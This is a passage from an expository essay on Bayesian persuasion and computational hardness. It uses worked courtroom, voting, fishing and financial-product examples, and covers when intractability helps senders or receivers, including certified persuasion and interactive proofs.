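Another is the square of four receivers from the hardness proof for public messages, in which each receiver gains in one state and loses in the others:

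| What the sender does | Average number who act | Each receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals the state | 1 | 0.125 |
| Uses the best public scheme | 2 | 0.109 |
| Uses the best private scheme | 2.4 | 0 |

For large graphs, finding a good public scheme is NP-hard. If the sender gives up and reveals the state, the receivers gain only a little. With 300 receivers whose graph splits evenly into three colours, the average number who act falls from 100 to 1, while each receiver's payoff rises by about a fifth. If the sender gives up and says nothing, the receivers get none of what they would have gained from the best public scheme. The best private scheme is easy to compute, but the receivers gain nothing from it either.

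Pan and colleagues provide one of the few published comparisons, though their sender errs by misjudging the receiver rather than by failing to solve a hard problem. The receiver in their model moves only part of the way from the prior to the belief given by Bayes' rule, then chooses among three actions. The sender prefers the riskier actions. The table shows the payoffs when the sender accounts for this partial updating and when the sender mistakenly assumes the receiver is Bayesian.

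| How far the receiver's belief moves | Sender allows for it | Sender assumes a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the way | Sender 0.33, receiver 0.33 | Sender 0, receiver 0 |
| A third of the way | Sender 0.50, receiver 0.25 | Sender 0.40, receiver 0.30 |

In the first row, the sender's messages are too weak to change what the receiver does, and both lose. In the second row, the messages are stronger than they need to be to induce the receiver's action, so the sender loses and the receiver gains.

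Adjusting a scheme to guard against such errors can also hurt the receiver. Li and Lin note that their basic adjustment gives the receiver a stronger reason to obey a recommendation but may lower the payoff the receiver expects before getting one. They design a second adjustment that never lowers this expected payoff, because their sender needs the receiver to keep participating.

A sender may also be less persuasive because it knows less. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024), taking away the sender's private information helps the receiver if good news is costlier to produce than bad news, and hurts the receiver if bad news is costlier.

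### Persuasion with good aims

Hardness also stops senders who want to help. In Dughmi and Xu's example of the financial adviser, the investor cares about short-term returns and the adviser about long-term ones. With two stocks, the expected returns are as follows, leaving out the tiny bonus that breaks ties:

| What the adviser does | Short-term return | Long-term return |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 1 | 1/3 |
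| Uses the best scheme | 1 | 5/9 |
| Reveals everything | 13/9 | 1/3 |

By the investor's own standard, the adviser's best scheme is worth no more than silence, and full disclosure is worth 44 percent more. But an investor who will later regret having ignored the long term is better off with the scheme, which raises the long-term return from 1/3 to 5/9. If the adviser cannot find the scheme, that investor misses this gain. The best scheme is easy to find for two stocks, but when the investor buys a portfolio of stocks whose returns depend on one another, even approximating it can be NP-hard.

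Hardness does not limit a sender who wants exactly what a single Bayesian receiver wants, because revealing everything is then optimal and requires no search. It therefore obstructs well-meaning senders mainly when they want to overrule a receiver's preferences or coordinate several receivers. For example, a navigation service that wants to shorten the average journey has to coordinate drivers. If it reveals everything because no fast algorithm guarantees a better worst-case result, the average journey can be up to a third longer than under the best public scheme, and the drivers bear that loss.

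### Receivers with wrong beliefs

If the receiver's prior is wrong, the sender's report can leave the receiver worse off than no report. Suppose the judge believes 40 percent of defendants are guilty, when the true share is a third. Without a report, the judge still acquits everyone and is right 67 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best scheme is now to report two thirds of the innocent as guilty, so the judge is right only 56 percent of the time. A judge who errs in the other direction does better than one with a correct prior. If the judge believes 30 percent are guilty, the prosecutor can report only 3/7 of the innocent as guilty, and the judge is right 71 percent of the time.

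The judge who believes the figure is 40 percent would not notice the harm in advance, because by that judge's own calculation the chance of a correct verdict is 60 percent with or without the reports. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, distinguishes welfare measured by the receiver's own beliefs from welfare measured by the correct beliefs. Having some information can be worse than having none only by the second measure.

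Whitmeyer gives an example of a person who knows the prior but overreacts to news. A risky action yields 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is at least 60 percent. The prior is 50 percent. A favourable message should raise the person's belief to 56 percent, but it raises it to 62.5 percent, so the person takes the risk. The message arrives in eight cases out of nine, so the information lowers the person's average payoff by about 1.7 compared with having none.

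*The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) proves that people who underreact to information never do worse than they would with none, while an adversary can make the losses of people who overreact arbitrarily large. The adversary in that theorem also designs the available choices and their payoffs. A sender who controls only the messages can't raise the stakes this way, but a platform that both advises customers and sets the terms of the deals might. The theorem also applies to many wrong priors. With two states and two messages, someone with a wrong prior always overreacts to one of the messages, as the judge whose prior is 40 percent does to "guilty".

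Underreaction can give the receiver more than the floor. A judge whose belief moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires convicts only if the true chance of guilt is at least 2/3. A prosecutor who knows this reports just a quarter of the innocent as guilty, so the judge is right 5/6 of the time.

Limits on what the receiver can do may have a similar effect. Suppose a Bayesian judge may convict at most half of all defendants, and the prosecutor slightly prefers to convict the guilty. The prosecutor again reports a quarter of the innocent as guilty, so that no innocent defendant takes a guilty one's place among the permitted convictions. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, a tighter limit never hurts the receiver when there are two states and the sender partly shares the receiver's interests. It also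 shows that a tighter limit can hurt the receiver when there are more than two states.

### Small losses and framing

Receivers who overlook small losses can also fall slightly below the floor. The judge who follows the sender's recommendation unless ignoring it would gain more than 0.1 convicts 74 percent of defendants and is right 59 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the sender is silent. That is about 22 more wrong verdicts in 300 cases. Dughmi and Xu's definition of an epsilon-persuasive scheme limits the average shortfall to epsilon, but under Xu's looser definition the losses from many messages can add up to more than that.

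A prosecutor who falls short of the best scheme can do such a judge less harm. If the prosecutor reports only half of the innocent as guilty, the judge is back at the floor. But in Xu's other model, users decide once whether to follow a platform. If they know how it behaves, they never fall below the floor, because they could always ignore it.

Framing has no such limit. In the kind of framing that Dütting and colleagues study, a prosecutor whose wording raises the judge's belief in guilt from a third to one half can have everyone convicted without sending any informative reports. The judge is then right only a third of the time, half as often as if the prosecutor had stayed silent.

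### Senders who make no commitment

Even if the sender cannot commit, the receiver does no worse than by acting on the prior alone, provided the receiver correctly anticipates what the sender will do. A judge who ignores a prosecutor's empty claims of guilt acquits everyone and is right two thirds of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication gives the sender more than the persuasion model does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that the sender can still reach the optimal value in equilibrium if the receiver can suitably punish the sender.

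But losing commitment may also prevent useful communication. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a sender whose overall mix of messages is observable, although the receiver can't check which message went with which state. When their incentives are sufficiently opposed, the sender can't credibly convey any information. The receiver then gets only the floor payoff and loses whatever a committed sender would have revealed.

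When talk is cheap, a less informed sender can be better for both sides. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a receiver can act or do nothing, which is worth 0 to both parties. Acting has these payoffs:

| State | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −2 |

A fully informed sender recommends acting in states A and B, so the receiver ignores the advice and both get nothing. A sender who can tell only whether the state is A recommends acting in that state alone, because the sender would lose 1/2 on average if the receiver acted in the others. The receiver can trust this advice, and each party gets 1/3. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) proves that, in its setting, whenever a sender gains from having less precise information, the receiver gains too.

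The floor does not protect a receiver who trusts a dishonest sender. A judge who believes a sender that always reports "guilty" is right only a third of the time. *Verification Required* (2026) tested language models by having a Grok 4.1 model try to persuade a GPT-5 model under three sets of rules. The receiver's judgment was best with verifiable disclosure, worse with a mix of verifiable and unverifiable claims, and worst with cheap talk, partly because it became too pessimistic.

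### Receivers who affect one another

With several receivers whose choices don't affect one another, each can still expect to do at least as well as with no messages by ignoring the ones they get. If their choices do affect one another, a receiver who ignores the messages may still end up worse off, because the others respond to the messages they get.

A variant of Castiglioni and Gatti's election with seven voters shows how persuasion can hurt receivers. Suppose the payoffs of the six paired voters depend on whether the sender's candidate wins, not on how they vote. Each gains 1/2 from a win in one of the three states and loses 1 from a win in either of the other two. Without information, the six vote against the candidate, who loses, and their payoffs are zero. With the sender's best private scheme, the candidate always wins, and each of the six loses 1/2 on average.

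The voters still have no reason to disobey. The candidate gets exactly the four votes needed, so each voter the sender asks for a vote decides the election. In those cases the voter's expected payoff is zero whether the candidate wins or loses. Each voter's losses come from the other half of cases, when the sender doesn't ask that voter and the candidate wins with other people's votes. The sender can compute this scheme easily. A rule requiring the sender to address the voters publicly would protect them, because no public message can win the candidate more than three votes.

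Even an honest announcement can leave every receiver worse off. Suppose two fishing crews know that fish breed in one of two bays, but not which one. If both crews fish offshore, each earns 3. If one crew fishes the breeding bay while the other stays offshore, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both fish the breeding bay, each earns 1. A crew that goes to the wrong bay loses 10 and doesn't affect the other crew's earnings. Without information, both crews stay offshore. If someone publicly names the right bay, each crew does better by going there whatever the other does, so both go and their earnings fall from 3 to 1. In games like this, full disclosure can't serve as the baseline for measuring harm, and a sender who reveals everything because the best scheme is too hard to find may hurt the receivers more than one who says nothing.

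## Receivers face hard problems too

The protection argument covers only the limits on the sender's computing power. In the standard model, the receiver hears a message, works out the exact posterior and takes the best action, however many states there are. A Bayesian receiver is guaranteed to do no worse than with no message only because of this assumption. A receiver who miscalculates may act on a belief that the message doesn't support. Most people have far less computing power than the platforms that advise them. If the receiver's problem is hard too, intractability could help the sender.

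### Finding a case and checking it

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies a sender who chooses which facts to report. The problem specifies the possible states and their probabilities, a claim that is true in some of them, and a set of facts, each of which rules out some states. The sender wants to raise the receiver's belief in the claim to a given threshold. Wojtowicz proves that deciding whether any selection of facts can do this is NP-complete. A convincing selection can therefore be hard to find, but anyone who receives one can check it with simple arithmetic.

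Wojtowicz suggests this is one reason people accept arguments from others even when all the information is public, and why law and politics employ so much skilled labour. AI could make the search much easier.

The proof has a gap, in both the preprint and the published version. It starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets on a list contain every element exactly once. Each element gets two states, and the claim is true only in one extra state. Each set gets a fact that rules out the second state of every element in the set and the first state of every element outside it. The sender must rule out everything except the extra state. The second states are all ruled out if the chosen sets cover every element, and the first states are all ruled out if no element belongs to every chosen set. Wojtowicz treats the second condition as if it meant that no two chosen sets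 overlap.

The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} show the difference. No element belongs to all three, so reporting all three facts makes the receiver certain of the claim. But any two of the sets overlap, so there is no exact cover. The instances in the proof are also easy to solve. No fact rules out the extra state, so reporting another fact can't hurt the sender, who can report everything and see whether that is enough.

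The theorem is still true, and a reduction from another NP-complete problem, set cover, proves it. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k of the n sets on a list, with k less than n, contain every element between them. To make the sender's choice difficult, each fact must do some damage as well as some good:

- Each element has a state in which the claim is false, with weight n. (Weights are relative probabilities.)
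- Each set has a state in which the claim is true, with weight 1.
- In one further state, also with weight 1, the claim is false, and no fact rules this state out.
- The fact for a set rules out the false states of the set's elements and the set's own true state.

If the sender reports r facts and u elements remain uncovered, then

```
odds that the claim is true = (n − r) / (1 + n·u)
```

Let the threshold be odds of n − k. If the chosen sets cover every element, u is zero and the sender reaches the threshold as long as r is at most k. If any element is left uncovered, the odds are below 1, which is too low. The sender therefore succeeds exactly when k sets are enough to cover every element.

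For a small example, suppose a defendant could have entered a house by the door, the window or the roof, each with weight 1. There are four innocent explanations with weight 3 and a fifth with weight 1. The prosecutor has three pieces of evidence:

- A rules out the first and second innocent explanations, and the door.
- B rules out the third and fourth, and the window.
- C rules out the second and third, and the roof.

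| Evidence shown | Weight of guilt | Weight of innocence | Judge's belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 19 percent |
| Any one piece | 2 | 7 | 22 percent |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 | 4 | 20 percent |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A judge who convicts when her belief in guilt reaches 50 percent will convict only if she sees A and B and nothing else. If instead B ruled out only the third explanation and C ruled out the second and fourth, no two pieces would cover all four explanations, and her belief could never exceed 22 percent. A prosecutor with three pieces of evidence has eight selections to try, but one with a hundred pieces has about 10^30.

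All three pieces of evidence are accurate, and together they prove the defendant innocent. The prosecutor wins because Wojtowicz's receiver infers nothing from what the sender leaves out. A judge who knew that C existed and insisted on seeing it would acquit without solving a hard problem.

A sender who narrowly misses the threshold may also lose very little. With 100 facts and k = 50, the threshold in this construction is a belief of 98.04 percent. If the smallest cover has 51 sets, the sender can still reach 98.00 percent.

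The hardness affects the other side as well as the sender. A defence lawyer looking for the selection of facts that makes the best case for innocence faces the same kind of problem. If both sides have to search, the one with more computing power or better algorithms has the advantage, and in a dispute between an individual and a platform, that is probably the platform.

### When checking is hard

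Checking a case is easy in Wojtowicz's model because the input lists every state. When a state combines many parts, even the receiver's posterior can be hard to compute. Computer scientists often describe such situations with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, as symptoms depend on diseases.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the main results. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logical formula. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating conditional probabilities is also NP-hard.

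A courtroom example shows why approximation doesn't help. A judge considers guilt and innocence equally likely and knows exactly how a clue arises. If the defendant is guilty, the clue appears when n coin tosses satisfy a particular formula with n variables. If the defendant is innocent, it appears when n + 10 coins all land heads. The judge sees the clue but not the coins. The clue proves innocence if the formula has no solution, but makes guilt at least 99.9 percent likely if it has one or more. An estimate within 49 percentage points of the true posterior would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. Simulation is also impractical, because with 50 variables and one solution the clue appears only about once in 2 × 10^15 runs.

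According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), finding the single most probable explanation in a network, rather than computing a probability, is also NP-hard in general, even if an approximation is enough.

These results, like those for the sender, are for the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins concludes that inference becomes hard when variables are close to deterministic. In the courtroom example, the coins completely determine whether the clue appears, but much everyday evidence is noisier.

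Inference can be hard even when everyone is honest. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies people who want to know whether a statement is true. Each person gets one private piece of evidence, and in every round tells their contacts which answer now seems more likely. The first two rounds are simple, because people announce what their own evidence suggests and then add up the evidence behind their contacts' announcements. In later rounds, two contacts may agree only because both listened to the same third person, and a rational listener has to allow for that overlap.

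The paper proves that telling whether a person's correct belief is almost 0 or almost 1 is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more. The problem is already NP-hard by the third round, and it is PSPACE-hard even with at most fifty different kinds of private evidence. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017), gives a polynomial-time method for networks in which everyone also hears directly from the people their contacts listen to.

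These results suggest that sharing information protects receivers less when they share only their conclusions, because they may be unable to work out what those conclusions imply. The receivers who spoiled a sender's private scheme showed one another the actual messages.

A receiver who can't interpret a message can't tell whether following its recommendation is wise. The receiver can still ignore the message and do as well as if it had never been sent, but then gains nothing from the information in it.

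### Bad assets that buyers cannot find

So far nobody has made the receiver's problem hard on purpose. A seller of financial products may be able to do so.

The journal version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* explains why buyers once thought they were safe. A bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells a claim on the first $80 million of payments, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. It knows whether the default rate is 10 or 15 percent, but the buyer doesn't. The higher rate lowers the expected value of all the mortgages by $5 million, but if defaults are independent, it lowers the expected value of the senior tranche by only about $150,000, so the bank's private knowledge hardly matters to the buyer.

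*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the longer working paper by Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), shows that this reassurance can fail when a bank sells many products at once. In their model, each loan belongs to a class, such as loans from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in good classes default half the time, and those in bad classes always default. Buyers can see which classes each product draws on, but only the bank knows which classes are bad.

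Suppose the bank divides 400,000 loans from 10,000 classes into 1,000 products of 400 loans each, and 200 of the classes are bad. Each product pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of its loans default. If the bank spreads the loans at random, each product has about eight bad ones, and about four products fail. If it packs the bad loans into 100 products, 80 in each, about 87 fail. The bad loans are the same in both cases, but a small excess of them is enough to push a product over its limit.

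A buyer with unlimited computing power could check all of the roughly 10^424 possible sets of 200 classes to see whether some group of products contains suspiciously many classes from one set. But a simpler test would catch this particular bank, because two rigged products share about 42 classes, while two honestly made ones share about 16.

Arora and colleagues examine this test and several others, and work out how large a hidden pattern can be, as the market grows, before a known method finds it. They then assume that no fast algorithm does better. Their assumption concerns a planted dense subgraph, a looser version of the planted clique, and other researchers have proposed it as a basis for encryption. Because the assumption is about average cases and the seller draws the hard instance, this problem is much closer to cryptography than the sender's problems are.

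The buyers' loss from bad classes depends on the type of product. The table shows this loss as a multiple of the loss when the bank sells the loans directly. It uses the paper's formulas with all constants set to one, for a million classes and 100,000 products of 10,000 loans each.

| Product | Random mixing | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all or nothing | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Pays less as defaults rise past a limit | 0.001 | 0.03 |

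Buyers who can't detect the pattern do worse with all-or-nothing products than they would with plain loans. With the more common second type, rigging makes the loss about thirty times larger, but it is still far smaller than the loss on plain loans. Products made from other products are more vulnerable. In a large enough market, an all-or-nothing product built from other all-or-nothing products almost never fails if the bank mixes the loans at random, but almost always fails if it hides a pattern.

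Buyers who know they can't check a product will assume the worst, which protects them mainly by preventing trade and also hurts honest sellers. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a bank needs cash and values a dollar of loans at 90 cents. If it has a typical number of bad classes, it loses 2.3 percent of the portfolio's full value when buyers can check its products and 8.5 percent when they can't. It would lose 6.2 percent by selling the loans directly and 9 percent by selling nothing.

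The model is highly simplified, and Arora and colleagues note that historical data may not show whether banks ever hid such patterns. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the rigging even after the losses occur.

A rule about how to construct the products can remove the problem. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that the seller combine assets in a fixed, published pattern. The seller can still choose where each asset goes. But the pattern is an expander graph, in which any small group of assets spreads over almost as many different products as possible, so the seller cannot pack many bad assets into a few products. The buyer only has to check that the seller used the published pattern.

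If each asset goes into 20 products, and every small group of assets reaches at least 19 products per asset, then rearranging the bad assets changes the total value of a tranche by at most a tenth of the value that the bad assets lack. This guarantee also holds for many kinds of correlated assets, but the number of bad assets times the number of products each goes into must be less than the total number of products. The bank with 200 bad classes would not qualify, because each class goes into 40 products, which gives 8,000, and there are only 1,000 products.

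Zuckerman also considers using a cryptographic function of the current time to decide the arrangement, but the seller could try many different times and use the one that gives the most profitable result.

### Cryptography that protects receivers

The same weakness threatens the commitment that the persuasion model assumes. Suppose the prosecutor announces the best scheme from the courtroom example, and each report carries a certificate that the announced procedure produced it. If the prosecutor can secretly discard an "innocent" report and run the procedure once more, the share of innocent defendants who receive a "guilty" report with a genuine certificate rises from half to three quarters. A judge who trusts the certificates then convicts 83 percent of defendants and reaches the correct verdict in only half of all cases. With unlimited reruns, the judge convicts everyone and is correct in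 a third of cases.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) studies this problem for bank stress tests. A regulator who reveals nothing leaves weak banks undisciplined, but one who reveals everything may start a run, so the best disclosure rule may be partly random. After seeing the message the rule generates, the regulator may want to suppress it. Azar's solution hides the message from the regulator. The regulator, as the sender, learns the state, but only the receiver sees the message, along with proof that the announced rule generated it. The regulator can't hold back unfavourable messages because it doesn't know which ones they are.

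Azar proves that this arrangement is equivalent in power to secure two-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties compute something together while each learns only its own result. The two are connected through a simple exchange called random oblivious transfer. The sender gets two random strings, X0 and X1. The receiver gets a random bit B and the matching string, X_B, but never learns the other string. The sender never learns B.

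Certified persuasion can produce this exchange directly. The state is the pair of strings, and the signaling scheme picks one of them at random and sends it with its number. Hiding the message from the sender then hides B.

For the opposite direction, Azar first turns the random exchange into one in which the receiver chooses. The sender has two messages, M0 and M1, and the receiver wants message b without revealing the choice. Writing ⊕ for addition without carrying in binary, the receiver sends d and the sender replies with C0 and C1:

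```
d  = b ⊕ B
C0 = M_d ⊕ X0        C1 = M_(1⊕d) ⊕ X1
```

The receiver computes C_B ⊕ X_B, which equals M_b. The sender learns nothing about b, because B is random and hides it. The receiver can't read the other message, because it doesn't know the string that hides it. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that this kind of exchange is enough to carry out any efficient two-party computation, including drawing a message from a signaling scheme.

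Here computational hardness protects the receiver. To see the message, a sender would have to break encryption that uses random keys. The security of that encryption can depend on the difficulty of factoring or of newer problems meant to be hard even for quantum computers.

But the protection is narrow. Auditors still have to confirm that the state fed into the procedure is the true one. The sender can also refuse to take part after learning the state, although the receiver sees the refusal and can draw conclusions from it. And the procedure enforces whatever scheme the sender announced. If that is the prosecutor's best scheme, a judge who would otherwise have ignored the prosecutor can now be persuaded but is no better off.

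### Proofs that a weak receiver can check

Interactive proofs protect a receiver without relying on any unproved conjecture. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s, and László Babai did so independently. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has very little. The verifier asks random questions and almost certainly catches a prover who makes a false claim.

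One such method, the sum-check protocol, lets the verifier confirm a sum that is far too long to add up. For example, the sender might claim that the values of g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy add up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

1. The sender adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and reports the result as a function of x, which is 4x + 3. The receiver checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. They are 3 and 7.
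2. The receiver picks a random x, say 5, where the function equals 23. The sender reports g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. The receiver checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23.
3. The receiver picks a random y, say 7, where the second function equals 96, and checks that g(5, 7) is also 96.

A sender who claimed the total was 11 would have to report a different line in the first step. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values of x, so the receiver's random choice almost always leaves the sender with another false claim to defend. Over both rounds, the sender avoids detection with probability at most 2/101.

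With 50 variables instead of two, the full sum has about 10^15 terms, but the receiver checks only 50 lines and a single value of the formula. If the prime is about 10^18, the receiver accepts a false claim with probability at most 5 × 10^-17.

Probabilities in a Bayesian network are sums of this kind, so a sender could prove that a posterior is correct even if the receiver could never calculate it. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. In principle, a bank could therefore prove that its products contain no hidden pattern of bad loans, although Arora and colleagues point out that this probably has no short written proof.

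An interactive proof requires an honest sender to do a lot of computation. If the sender adds up all 2^n terms, 10^26 operations are enough for about 86 variables, and real portfolios may be far larger. Zuckerman's fixed pattern reassures buyers with much less computation. An interactive proof also covers only the stated mathematical claim. The prosecutor could prove that A and B make guilt 50 percent likely without mentioning C.

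### Who chooses the hard problem

In these cases, what matters most is who produces the hard problem and who has to solve it.

| Case | Who produces the problem | Who has to solve it | Whom the hardness helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public messages to crowds and voters | Nobody on purpose | The sender | Receivers, in some cases |
| Choosing which facts to report | Nobody on purpose | The sender, and anyone seeking the best reply | Whoever can search better |
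| Interpreting evidence or other people's opinions | Usually nobody on purpose | The receiver | A sender who already knows the answer |
| Rigged financial products | The seller, at random | The buyer | The seller |
| Certified persuasion | Both parties, through random keys | A sender who wants to see the message | The receiver |
| Interactive proofs | The receiver, through random questions | A sender who makes a false claim | The receiver, with no conjecture needed |

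Platforms write the contracts, assemble the bundles and decide how to present the options, so they can often choose the hard problem, as the defender does in cryptography. Individual customers rarely have that power unless a regulator or an agreed procedure gives them the random choice or takes that choice away from the seller.
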